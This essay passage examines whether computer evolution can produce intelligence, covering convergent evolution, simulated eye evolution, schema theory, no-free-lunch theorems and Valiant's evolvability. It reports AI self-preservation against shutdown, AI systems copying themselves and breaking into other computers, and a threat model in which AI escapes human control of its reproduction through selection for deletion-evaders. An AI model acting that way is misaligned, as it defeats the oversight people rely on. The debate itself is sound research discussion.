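The astronomer Carl Sagan and the biologist Ernst Mayr debated this in 1995, in an exchange quoted in *Paleontological Tests* (Lineweaver, 2007). Sagan saw a trend towards intelligence in the fossil record, because "it is better to be smart than to be stupid". Mayr replied that intelligence evolved in only one of more than 28 phyla (the main groups of animals), or perhaps two counting octopuses and their relatives. Within that one phylum, only a small branch of the primates became highly intelligent. Sagan answered that single-celled organisms did become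 intelligent, since they are our ancestors. Lineweaver sides with Mayr, who meant the lines that stayed single-celled after ours split off. Bacteria alone have had about three billion years to become intelligent.

The best evidence for a trend comes from measurements of fossil skulls. They give each animal a score for brain size relative to body size:

score = brain weight / (c × body weight^(2/3))

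The constant c is chosen so that the average living mammal scores 1. With a power of 2/3, an animal eight times as heavy as another needs a brain four times as heavy to get the same score. Some researchers use a power of 3/4 instead. Humans score about 8, and scores along the line of ancestors leading to us rise steeply over the past 200 million years. Lineweaver objects that people chose this measure because humans are extreme on it. Relative nose length would rise just as steeply along the line leading to elephants, yet nobody concludes that evolution tends towards long noses. Most of the groups that split off from our line kept roughly the same relative brain size afterwards.

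Dolphins, birds, and the group that includes hoofed animals and carnivores are exceptions, because their relative brain size also grew. Lineweaver attributes this growth to the ancestor they share with us, which already had a small brain and genes that made that brain easy to enlarge. If so, these exceptions give little reason to expect the same from programs, which have no such ancestor. The explanation is weaker for octopuses, because the last ancestor they share with us had only a very primitive nervous system.

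### Replaying the tape of life

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that the history of life would turn out completely differently if it were replayed. His main evidence was the Burgess Shale, a deposit of Cambrian fossils about 500 million years old. *Alternative Pathways in Astrobiology* explains that these animals had many strange body plans, only a few of which survive today. Gould saw no sign that the survivors were better designed, so he compared mass extinctions to lotteries. If a small animal called Pikaia had died out, there might have been no vertebrates, and so no people. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* adds that the length of the replay matters. Populations that all move towards the same nearby solution in a short replay may not reach the best solution in a long one.

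Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, drew the opposite conclusion from much of the same evidence. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, calls evolution "remarkably predictable" because separate lines so often arrive at similar solutions, which biologists call convergence. Flight, for example, evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. He argues that the Earth offers a limited number of ways to live, and that each poses problems with a limited number of engineering solutions. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression*, a study of fish in extreme environments, treats both chance and repetition in evolution as well established, and the question of when evolution repeats itself as still open.

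Octopuses and crows are useful test cases for whether convergence extends to minds, because both solve problems and evolved large brains separately from us. But Barton and Barrett (2025) emphasise in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* that similar behaviour can have different causes. For example, New Caledonian crows select tools they will need later. This may mean they can imagine the future, but researchers disagree about whether a simpler explanation is enough.

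Barton and Barrett also doubt that we can separate thinking from the senses and the body. In primates, for example, visual signals reach many of the brain areas that researchers credit with memory and planning. An octopus has about two-thirds of its neurons in its arms, an arrangement with no human equivalent. Barton and Barrett ask why people call crows feathered apes but nobody calls humans wingless crows. Crows and octopuses are good evidence that learning and problem solving can evolve more than once, but much weaker evidence that a clever animal will think as we do.

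### Simulated animals that evolved eyes

Researchers at MIT, Lund University and elsewhere replayed a small part of evolution in a computer. Tiwary, Young and colleagues (2025), in *What if eye...?*, started with agents that had one eye containing a single light receptor. Mutations could add or remove eyes and receptors, or change where the eyes were placed. Each new agent then learned its task from scratch by reinforcement learning, and its score decided whether its design influenced the next generation. There were 16 agents in a generation. The researchers ran the search five times for each task, with these typical results after 50 generations:

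| Task | Eyes that evolved |
|---|---|
| Navigation: get through a maze quickly without hitting the walls | Seven small eyes spread around the body, with 4 receptors each |
| Detection: find the "food" among three similar spheres | Two forward-facing eyes, with 225 receptors each |

A wide view helped agents in the maze, while a sharp one helped them with the spheres. Some early maze agents had many eyes with one receptor each, like an insect's compound eye. Around generation 15, many began to evolve fewer eyes with more receptors, an unusual design that resembles the eyes of strepsipterans, a group of parasitic insects. Tiwary and colleagues think compound eyes were outcompeted because the simulation omits some of their advantages, such as the way they pack together.

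In a second experiment, the detection agents' eyes stayed in place and only the pupils could change. A smaller pupil gives a sharper image, but halving its radius cuts the light to a quarter. The pupils shrank until they were almost pinholes, and performance levelled off. At generation 30 the researchers allowed mutations in a transparent layer in front of the receptors. Performance fell at first because the layer's random shapes scattered the light. Over later generations the layer became a focusing lens, so the pupils could widen again without blurring the image.

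Lund University announced that the creatures developed sight although they "weren't given any instructions". Nobody specified which eyes should evolve, but Tiwary and colleagues supplied a great deal beforehand:

- Every body was a sphere of the same size, with outward-facing eyes spaced evenly along its equator and the same arrangement on the left and right.
- Every agent had a neural network and a ready-made learning method. It could also sense when it touched something.
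- The layer that became a lens was a grid of 16 adjustable numbers, plus one for how strongly it bent light.
- In the detection task, the fitness function rewarded progress towards the food. It gave 10 points for reaching it and took away 10 for reaching a wrong sphere and 2 for touching a wall.

### Why eyes are a poor guide to minds

These results support Conway Morris on a narrow point. When a task requires a sharp image and light obeys the usual laws, search tends to find the solutions that animals found, because only a few arrangements can form a sharp image and also collect enough light. We don't know whether the ways to build a mind are similarly limited. Two systems could both recognise food but differ in what they remember, how they reason and whether they care about anything else.

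The simulated eyes were also far from independent of one another. The encoding could describe about 10^20 combinations, but all of them were eyes on a sphere attached to a neural network. *The evolution of eyes and visually guided behaviour* (Nilsson, 2009) explains that even real eyes are only partly independent, because they share components. Dan-Eric Nilsson also worked on the simulation. An experiment to test whether whole minds converge would need different encodings, bodies and learning methods, and many tasks at once.

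In the experiment, larger neural networks improved performance only when the eyes also became sharper, so the useful size of a brain depended on the quality of its senses. But measuring performance does not show whether two networks solve a task in the same way.

### Three separate claims

The statement that an evolved machine need not be like us combines three claims, and the evidence for them differs.

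**An evolved system need not become intelligent**, as bacteria and Tierra's 22-instruction program show. It is much harder to determine how often intelligence evolves. We cannot simply count our own case, because every observer will find that intelligence evolved in their own history, however rare it is. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) questions whether humans are as exceptional as people assume, since several abilities once thought unique to us also occur in other species. If many separate artificial worlds produced general problem solvers without anyone rewarding general problem solving, intelligence would look like a normal result of evolution.

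**An intelligent system need not think like a human.** The variety of animal nervous systems supports this claim. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (Barron, Halina and Klein, 2023) identifies five major changes in how these systems process information, each of which made new kinds of thinking possible. The writer Kevin Kelly, quoted in *Evolution of Brains and Computers*, expects machines to be "artificial aliens" that share some of our traits but also have many that never evolved on Earth. If systems with unrelated origins turned out to solve problems by the same internal steps and make the same mistakes, that would count against the claim. Language models cannot settle this, because any likeness to us may come from the human text they were trained on. For the same reason, a system that evolved from a language model might think much more like us than one that began as random code.

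**An intelligent system need not have a human body or human motives.** The claim about bodies is easier to support. Sims's creatures swam and crawled in many ways, and *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution* reports that evolution found a variety of bodies for its simulated agents. If upright bodies with two hands evolved repeatedly, from different starting points and in different environments, that would be evidence against this claim.

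Human motives also reflect our history. Parental love helps children survive, but a program that makes finished copies of itself has no children to raise. Some motives may be more general. A system with almost any long-term goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not then achieve the goal. The philosopher Maarten Boudry finds this argument weak. In *What Does AI Want?*, he distinguishes the lasting drives of evolved animals from the narrow targets that people give to software. Chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so it is a poor test for agents that run other software and work towards a goal for days. If agents with very different goals and training consistently protected themselves, that would support the view that some motives are general. Evidence that their motives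 were humanlike would also have to include things like friendship or revenge.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Which motives evolve also depends on who or what does the selecting. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), distinguish two situations. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the fitness criteria and decide which systems reproduce, so selection follows the breeder's aims, at least as far as the score captures them. In an "ecosystem" scenario, systems reproduce in an open environment, and selection favours whatever spreads. Tierra is a small example, since nobody wanted the parasites. Müller and colleagues warn that AI could move from the first situation to the second, roughly as follows:

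1. Developers already use variation and selection to improve prompts, models and agents.
2. Farmers kept control of their animals because they bred them for traits such as milk, which do not help an animal escape. AI developers select for intelligence, which might.
3. Unless control over reproduction is perfect, it favours the systems that are best at evading it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.
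4. Systems that reproduce freely will eventually take resources that people need.

The third step could happen quickly. Suppose that ten out of a million copies of a program can evade deletion and pass on this ability, and that a clean-up removes 99.9% of the others. About 1,000 ordinary copies and ten evaders remain. If both kinds multiply at the same rate until there are a million copies again, about 9,900 will be evaders. A second clean-up then leaves about 990 ordinary copies and 9,900 evaders, so evaders make up 91% of the population.

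Selfish or manipulative behaviour does not require human-level intelligence. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates much cleverer animals. AI systems that reproduce freely could therefore come to act selfishly without resembling humans in any other way.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but argues that the analogies make it seem closer than it is. He points out that human-made benchmarks determine which agents reproduce in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-editing coding system that Müller and colleagues cite as a step towards an ecosystem. Müller and colleagues also argue that control is weak when anyone can copy and modify a model. Boudry replies that many users with different preferences are still breeders,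 like the many people who bred dogs. If programs do escape, he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because most computer viruses depend on people for major improvements, while an AI agent might redesign itself.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeding can go wrong, because testers see only how a system behaves and may miss rare, catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other computers to do so. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve. Copying alone does not start evolution, because the copies must also differ in ways that they pass on and that affect how well they spread.

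Some cases fall between the two scenarios. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models systems that design their own successors while people still decide which ones receive computing power. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, therefore want regulators to have measurable thresholds for when a system is capable enough of evolving to need controls on its reproduction.

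## Do mathematics or biology set a limit on evolution in a computer?

Better programs or faster computers might overcome the obstacles described so far, such as stalled evolution and the amount of computation needed to repeat natural history. A proof that no program can get past a certain point would be more serious. People sometimes cite mathematical theorems as proof of such a limit, and two biologists and a computer scientist have argued that only living things can evolve without limit or have general intelligence.

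### Holland's theory of genetic algorithms

John Holland explained how genetic algorithms work by describing how patterns called schemas spread through a population. A schema fixes some positions in a string and marks the rest with asterisks, which can stand for either 0 or 1, so 1\*\*\*1 matches every five-bit string that starts and ends with 1. The string 11011 matches 32 schemas, because each of its five positions can be either fixed or free. Testing that one string therefore gives a little information about all 32.

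Holland's schema theorem gives a minimum for the average number of strings that will match a schema in the next generation. In plain letters, the formula in MathWorld's *Holland's Schema Theorem* is

```
minimum = m × (f / F) × (1 − c × d / (L − 1)) × (1 − u)^k
```

- m is the number of strings that match the schema now, f is their average fitness, and F is the average fitness of the whole population.
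- c is the probability that two parents cross over, d is the distance between the schema's first and last fixed positions, and L is the length of the strings.
- u is the probability that a bit mutates, and k is the number of fixed positions.

Selection multiplies the number of matches by f/F. The other two factors allow for the copies that crossover and mutation may damage. Short schemas with few fixed positions and above-average fitness therefore tend to spread.

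Goldberg's example with five-bit strings shows what the theorem covers. The initial average fitness was 292.5, every pair crossed over, and no bit mutated.

| Schema | Matches at the start | Their average fitness | Minimum expected next | Matches in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1\*\*\*\* | 11000, 10011 | 468.5 | 3.2 | 3 |
| \*\*1\*\* | 01101 | 169 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 1\*\*\*1 | 10011 | 361 | 0 | 2 |

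Any cut separates the two ends of 1\*\*\*1, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any matches. There were two because crossover also created new matches, which the theorem doesn't count. The schema \*\*1\*\* had low fitness and died out a generation later, although the best string, 11111, needs a 1 in the middle. So the spread of above-average schemas doesn't guarantee a good search. The theorem holds whether a genetic algorithm finds the best string or gets stuck.

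Holland added the building-block hypothesis, that genetic algorithms work well when crossover can combine short, fit schemas into longer and fitter ones, to explain why the search should succeed. *An Overview of Schema Theory* describes the hypothesis as a first attempt to explain how evolution works from one generation to the next. It is not a theorem, and the mathematics does not always support it. *Schemata Evolution and Building Blocks* (1997) derives an equation that includes the schemas crossover creates, and finds no general preference for short schemas.

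### The Royal Road

In the early 1990s, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest tested the hypothesis in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?* They used the Royal Road, a problem designed to suit genetic algorithms. Each string has 64 bits, divided into eight blocks of eight. A block of eight 1s earns 8 points and an incomplete block earns nothing, so the best string scores 64. Crossover should help because it can combine a complete block from one parent with a different one from the other.

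The researchers compared a genetic algorithm with three hill climbers, which keep a single string and change one bit at a time. Two of them accepted only changes that raised the score. The third, random-mutation hill climbing, flipped a random bit and kept the change unless the score fell. These are the results of 200 runs:

| Method | Average number of tests to find the best string |
|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 61,334 |
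| Random-mutation hill climbing | 6,179 |
| The two hill climbers that accepted only improvements | Never found it within 256,000 |

Changing a single bit usually leaves the score the same, because a block adds nothing to the score until all eight of its bits are right. In *Fitness Landscapes*, Mitchell and Forrest explain that random-mutation hill climbing can move randomly across these flat stretches, while the other two hill climbers stop and start again.

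The genetic algorithm was slow partly because of "hitchhiking". When one string completed a block, its copies spread through the population and carried along any 0s it had elsewhere. The population then lost the 1s it needed for other blocks.

Mitchell and colleagues also calculated how long random-mutation hill climbing should take. A single block on its own needs about 301 tests. With eight blocks, more and more mutations fall on blocks that are already complete, which gives

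301.2 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) ≈ 6,549 tests

This is close to the measured average. An ideal genetic algorithm, which detects every complete block and saves it at once, would need only about 700. But it would have to be given the right blocks in advance, which would make the search unnecessary.

A real genetic algorithm can approach this ideal if the population stays varied. The researchers therefore designed a harder version with 128 bits, in which longer combinations of blocks earned only slightly more than shorter ones, and this weakened hitchhiking. The genetic algorithm reached the second and third of four levels much faster than random-mutation hill climbing, and reached the third about twice as often. Neither method reached the top level within a million tests. *When A Genetic Algorithm Outperforms Hill-Climbing* (Prügel-Bennett, 2004) describes another artificial problem,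 a slope interrupted by hurdles, on which a genetic algorithm with crossover clearly did best.

In these experiments, crossover helped on some problems and slowed the search on others. This weakens one reason for expecting genetic algorithms to be unusually powerful, but it does not show a limit on what evolution can reach.

### No free lunch

No search method can do well on every possible problem. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved that any two methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible ways of assigning scores to candidates, if we count only tests of new candidates. Even a method that always moves towards worse scores does as well, on average, as one that moves towards better scores.

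Four closed boxes are enough to show why. Each box is either empty or contains a prize, which gives 2^4 = 16 possible arrangements. Suppose we open the first box and find a prize. Eight arrangements fit this result, and the second box contains a prize in exactly four of them. Whatever we have seen so far, the next box is equally likely to be full or empty, so there is nothing to learn. Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, give a formula for the average number of boxes that any method must open to find a prize. With four boxes and n prizes, it is 5/(n + 1):

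| Prizes | Arrangements | Average number of boxes opened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

The remaining arrangement has no prize. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (Sroka, 2026) compared all 24 orders of testing four points on all 16 functions of this kind. The orders performed equally well across the full set, as the theorem predicts, but some did better than others on new test sets that Sroka built by adding and subtracting the functions.

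A little structure is enough to make one search order better than another. Suppose there are always two prizes, in neighbouring boxes. They must be in boxes 1 and 2, 2 and 3, or 3 and 4. Opening the boxes from left to right takes two tries on average to find a prize, while starting with box 2 and then trying box 3 takes only 1.33.

The theorem holds exactly when shuffling the scores of any problem in the set produces another problem in the set, and all the shuffled versions are equally likely. Few sets meet this condition. We can form 65,535 different sets from the 16 arrangements of four boxes, and only 31 of them contain every shuffled version of their members. Igel and Toussaint explain that realistic problems usually don't meet the condition because similar candidates tend to have similar scores. If we shuffled the scores of all possible antennas, a slightly bent version of a good antenna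 would be no more promising than a random piece of wire.

A similar theorem for learning implies that every learner is right only half the time on unseen yes-or-no cases, averaged over all possible ways of labelling them. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) points out that almost all these labellings are random noise. The chance that any program could shorten a random string by 41 bits or more is less than one in a trillion, whatever the string's length. Real data are much easier to compress. Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data about airline delays and clicks on advertisements into images, and gave them to neural networks designed for photographs. The networks learned to make useful predictions even though the tables had no spatial structure. The researchers conclude that one learner with a preference for simple patterns can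 handle many different subjects.

The theorem also applies equally to people and computers. A human brain would do no better than a coin toss on average over all possible labellings, yet people learn well in the world they live in. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) similarly argues that the theorem's assumption would make general intelligence futile, contrary to our experience. The theorem does show that a successful search needs some match between its method and its problems. Language models can help provide this match because their training gives them broad knowledge of the problems people care about.

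### What selection can learn from a score

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked a narrower question: which kinds of function can evolution find in a reasonable time? In *Evolvability* (Valiant, 2009), an organism has a circuit that receives n yes-or-no signals and gives a yes-or-no response. For each combination of signals there is a best response, and together these make up the ideal function. The circuit's performance is the share of situations in which it responds correctly minus the share in which it responds wrongly. Evolution repeats three steps:

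1. Produce a limited number of mutants of the current circuit.
2. Test each one on a limited sample of situations.
3. If any are clearly better, choose one of those. Otherwise choose one that is about as good as the current circuit.

Valiant calls a class of functions evolvable if this process, starting from any circuit, almost certainly gets close to whichever function in the class is ideal. The numbers of mutants, tests and generations must grow no faster than a fixed power of n and of the accuracy required.

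One evolvable class contains the functions that give "yes" when every signal in some hidden group, such as signals 1 and 4, is on. Evolution can find the group by adding, removing and swapping signals. With n signals, there are only about n² such mutations to try at each step, and Valiant proved that a path of improvements always exists when all combinations of signals are equally common.

Parity functions are different. They give "yes" when an odd number of the signals in a hidden group are on. Suppose the hidden group is signals 1 and 2, and a circuit uses signals 1, 2 and 3. It is right when signal 3 is off and wrong when signal 3 is on, so it is right half the time, which counts as zero performance. Every other wrong group also scores zero. With 100 signals, a circuit that wrongly includes or leaves out just one scores no better than a circuit that gets all 100 wrong, and there are about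 10^30 possible groups to search.

Other kinds of circuit do not avoid the problem. Valiant's proof relies on a result by Michael Kearns about learning from statistical queries, in which a learner can ask what share of examples has some property but cannot look at individual examples. Kearns proved that no such learner can find parity functions efficiently, and Valiant showed that anything evolvable can also be learned from statistical queries. In 2008 Vitaly Feldman proved that evolvability is equivalent to learning from a restricted kind of query, which asks only how well a proposed function agrees with the ideal one. He also proved that if the distribution of situations is fixed, every class of functions learnable from ordinary statistical queries is evolvable.

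A learner that sees individual examples can find a parity function with simple algebra. Each example gives one equation about which signals belong to the group, and slightly more than 100 random examples are usually enough to identify a group among 100 signals. Selection cannot use this method because a total score does not show in which situations the response was right.

This is a real limit, but it applies to living things as well as programs, and only to a single stage of evolution with one fixed goal. Valiant proposes that life gets further by "evolvable target pursuit", in which each stage evolves something useful that later stages can build on. For example, a parity function might depend on 50 hidden signals out of 100. If the environment first rewarded the right response to one of the 50, then to two, and so on, evolution would have to try at most 100 additions at each stage, or 5,000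 in total. The rewards for simpler operations in Avida helped in a similar way. The theory does not explain where a suitable series of stages comes from, and Valiant attributes it to a lucky combination of the environment and earlier evolution.

Valiant does not treat the result as an obstacle to machine intelligence. He suggests building human-level systems by learning, with training data that also cover what our ancestors learned through evolution.

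### The argument from uses that nobody can list

A much stronger claim comes from Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*. They argue that no algorithm can have general intelligence or evolve without limit, however much computing power it has. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence requires an ability to find new uses for things. A person with a leaking ceiling may wrap a cork in a waxed rag, push it into the hole and hold it there with tape.
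2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, or deduce one use from another. An engine block can drive a car, hold down papers or crack a coconut, but its use as a paperweight does not imply that its corners will open coconuts.
3. An algorithm works with objects, properties and operations that its programmer has defined. It can combine these in new ways, but cannot discover a property outside them.
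4. Therefore no algorithm can find new uses in the way organisms do.

Kauffman and Roli (2021) took the second step further in *The World Is Not a Theorem*. In 1265 nobody could have used a screwdriver to short an electrical connection, and we don't know what people will do with screwdrivers in the next thousand years. They conclude that the uses of a screwdriver do not form a mathematical set, because we can never establish which uses belong to it. If so, no theory based on sets can predict how life will evolve.

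Roli and colleagues think organisms escape the limit because they have goals of their own. An organism must keep rebuilding itself to stay alive, so some things are good or bad for it. An algorithm has no such needs, so nothing matters to it. They think a robot body would not help. A robot that has to open a coconut might bump into an engine block and register that it is hard and sharp, but it would not know that these properties matter and the block's position does not. If the solution took several steps, the robot also could not tell that it was making progress.

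Roli and colleagues apply the same reasoning to artificial life. They argue that Avida's programs can exploit new sources of energy only because the designers made those sources exploitable. Their evidence is that such systems stall, which resembles Kurzweil's argument that genetic algorithms level off.

Jaeger's later work places more emphasis on goals and relevance. In *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024), Jaeger and colleagues argue that an organism has to identify what matters before it can reason about a problem, and that no algorithm can fully capture this step. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2024), Jaeger contrasts the "large world" of organisms, where most problems are poorly defined, with the "small world" of algorithms, where every problem is well defined.

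### Does finding a use require a list?

The fact that nobody can list the uses of an object does not prove the argument's conclusion that no algorithm can find them, because a finite program can generate an unbounded set. For example, a program that lists every possible string of letters would eventually print every use of a screwdriver that anyone will ever write down. The link between undecidability and open-endedness also supports this objection, since a deterministic system can reach successful states that no algorithm can list.

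Roli and colleagues could rightly reply that a program can print a good idea without recognising it, so the program also needs a way to test its ideas. A test does not require a list of uses either. Thompson's genetic algorithm searched a fixed set of bit strings, yet it found a circuit that used physical effects nobody had listed. The algorithm had no representation of these effects, but it kept circuits that scored higher because of them.

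Roli and colleagues claim that an algorithm can find only properties that its programmers considered "at least implicitly". If this phrase covers only what the programmers had in mind, Thompson's circuit is a counterexample. If it covers everything that the program and its surroundings make possible, the claim is true by definition, but it is then equally true of animals, whose behaviour is implicit in the laws of physics in the same sense.

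Biological evolution has the same limitations as the coconut robot. DNA is a string written in four letters, and mutations occur whether or not they will be useful. Kauffman and Roli give the example of the swim bladder, which probably evolved from the lungs of fish after water got into them. Selection preserved the change because a lung containing both air and water helped fish control their depth, and no fish had to recognise this use.

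The criticism of Avida is stronger, because its programs run in a world made entirely of software. They cannot exploit electrical interference or sharp corners if the simulation has neither. But this limit exists because the simulated world is simple, and a more detailed one would give programs more to exploit. For example, a simulation of a screwdriver's atoms would include its hardness and its ability to conduct electricity, without anyone having to list its uses.

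Kauffman and Roli consider a similar objection and reply that physical laws at the lowest level cannot explain why hearts exist, since they exist because pumping blood helped animals to survive. This is a good point about explanation, but it does not show that an accurate simulation would fail to produce hearts, since selection would also operate inside it. Such a simulation could fail if some physical process is impossible to compute, but the argument about screwdrivers gives no evidence of one. The enormous amount of computation the simulation would need is a more serious obstacle.

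### The argument and the AI systems of 2026

In January 2022, Roli and colleagues described AI systems as successful mainly in narrow fields and largely unable to deal with ambiguity. Their example was a planning program that cannot recognise faces. By 2026, a single language model could make plans, describe photographs and write software from a vague request. Nobody gave these models a list of every task people might ask for. But when a model suggests an unusual use for an engine block, it may be repeating an idea from its training data.

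Mathematics is a better test, because a proof of an open problem cannot come straight from the training data. Roli and colleagues argued that the moment of insight in mathematical discovery is not algorithmic. They cited Andrew Wiles, who compared his work on Fermat's last theorem to stumbling through dark rooms until he found each light switch. Yet AlphaProof Nexus solved nine open problems, so an algorithm can make discoveries of this kind without whatever happens in a mathematician's mind at the moment of insight.

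The claim about goals has held up better. People chose the problems for AlphaProof Nexus and write the scoring functions for AlphaEvolve. An AI agent may set itself many smaller goals, but they serve a task someone gave it or tendencies it acquired in training. None of these systems has to rebuild itself to survive, as an organism does.

This difference affects what goals such systems might have, but not necessarily what they can do. Roli and colleagues define general intelligence to include the ability to choose one's own goals, but they accept that algorithms without it may still become powerful and have "quite impressive and general abilities". Their argument does not rule out general intelligence if the term covers only learning and problem solving.

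They also concede that experiments might never distinguish an organism's agency from a sophisticated imitation of it. They prefer their own account because it explains more about living things, including how organisms maintain and repair themselves. That may be a good reason for biologists to adopt it, but if there is a limit on what algorithms can do, there would have to be some task at which algorithms fail.
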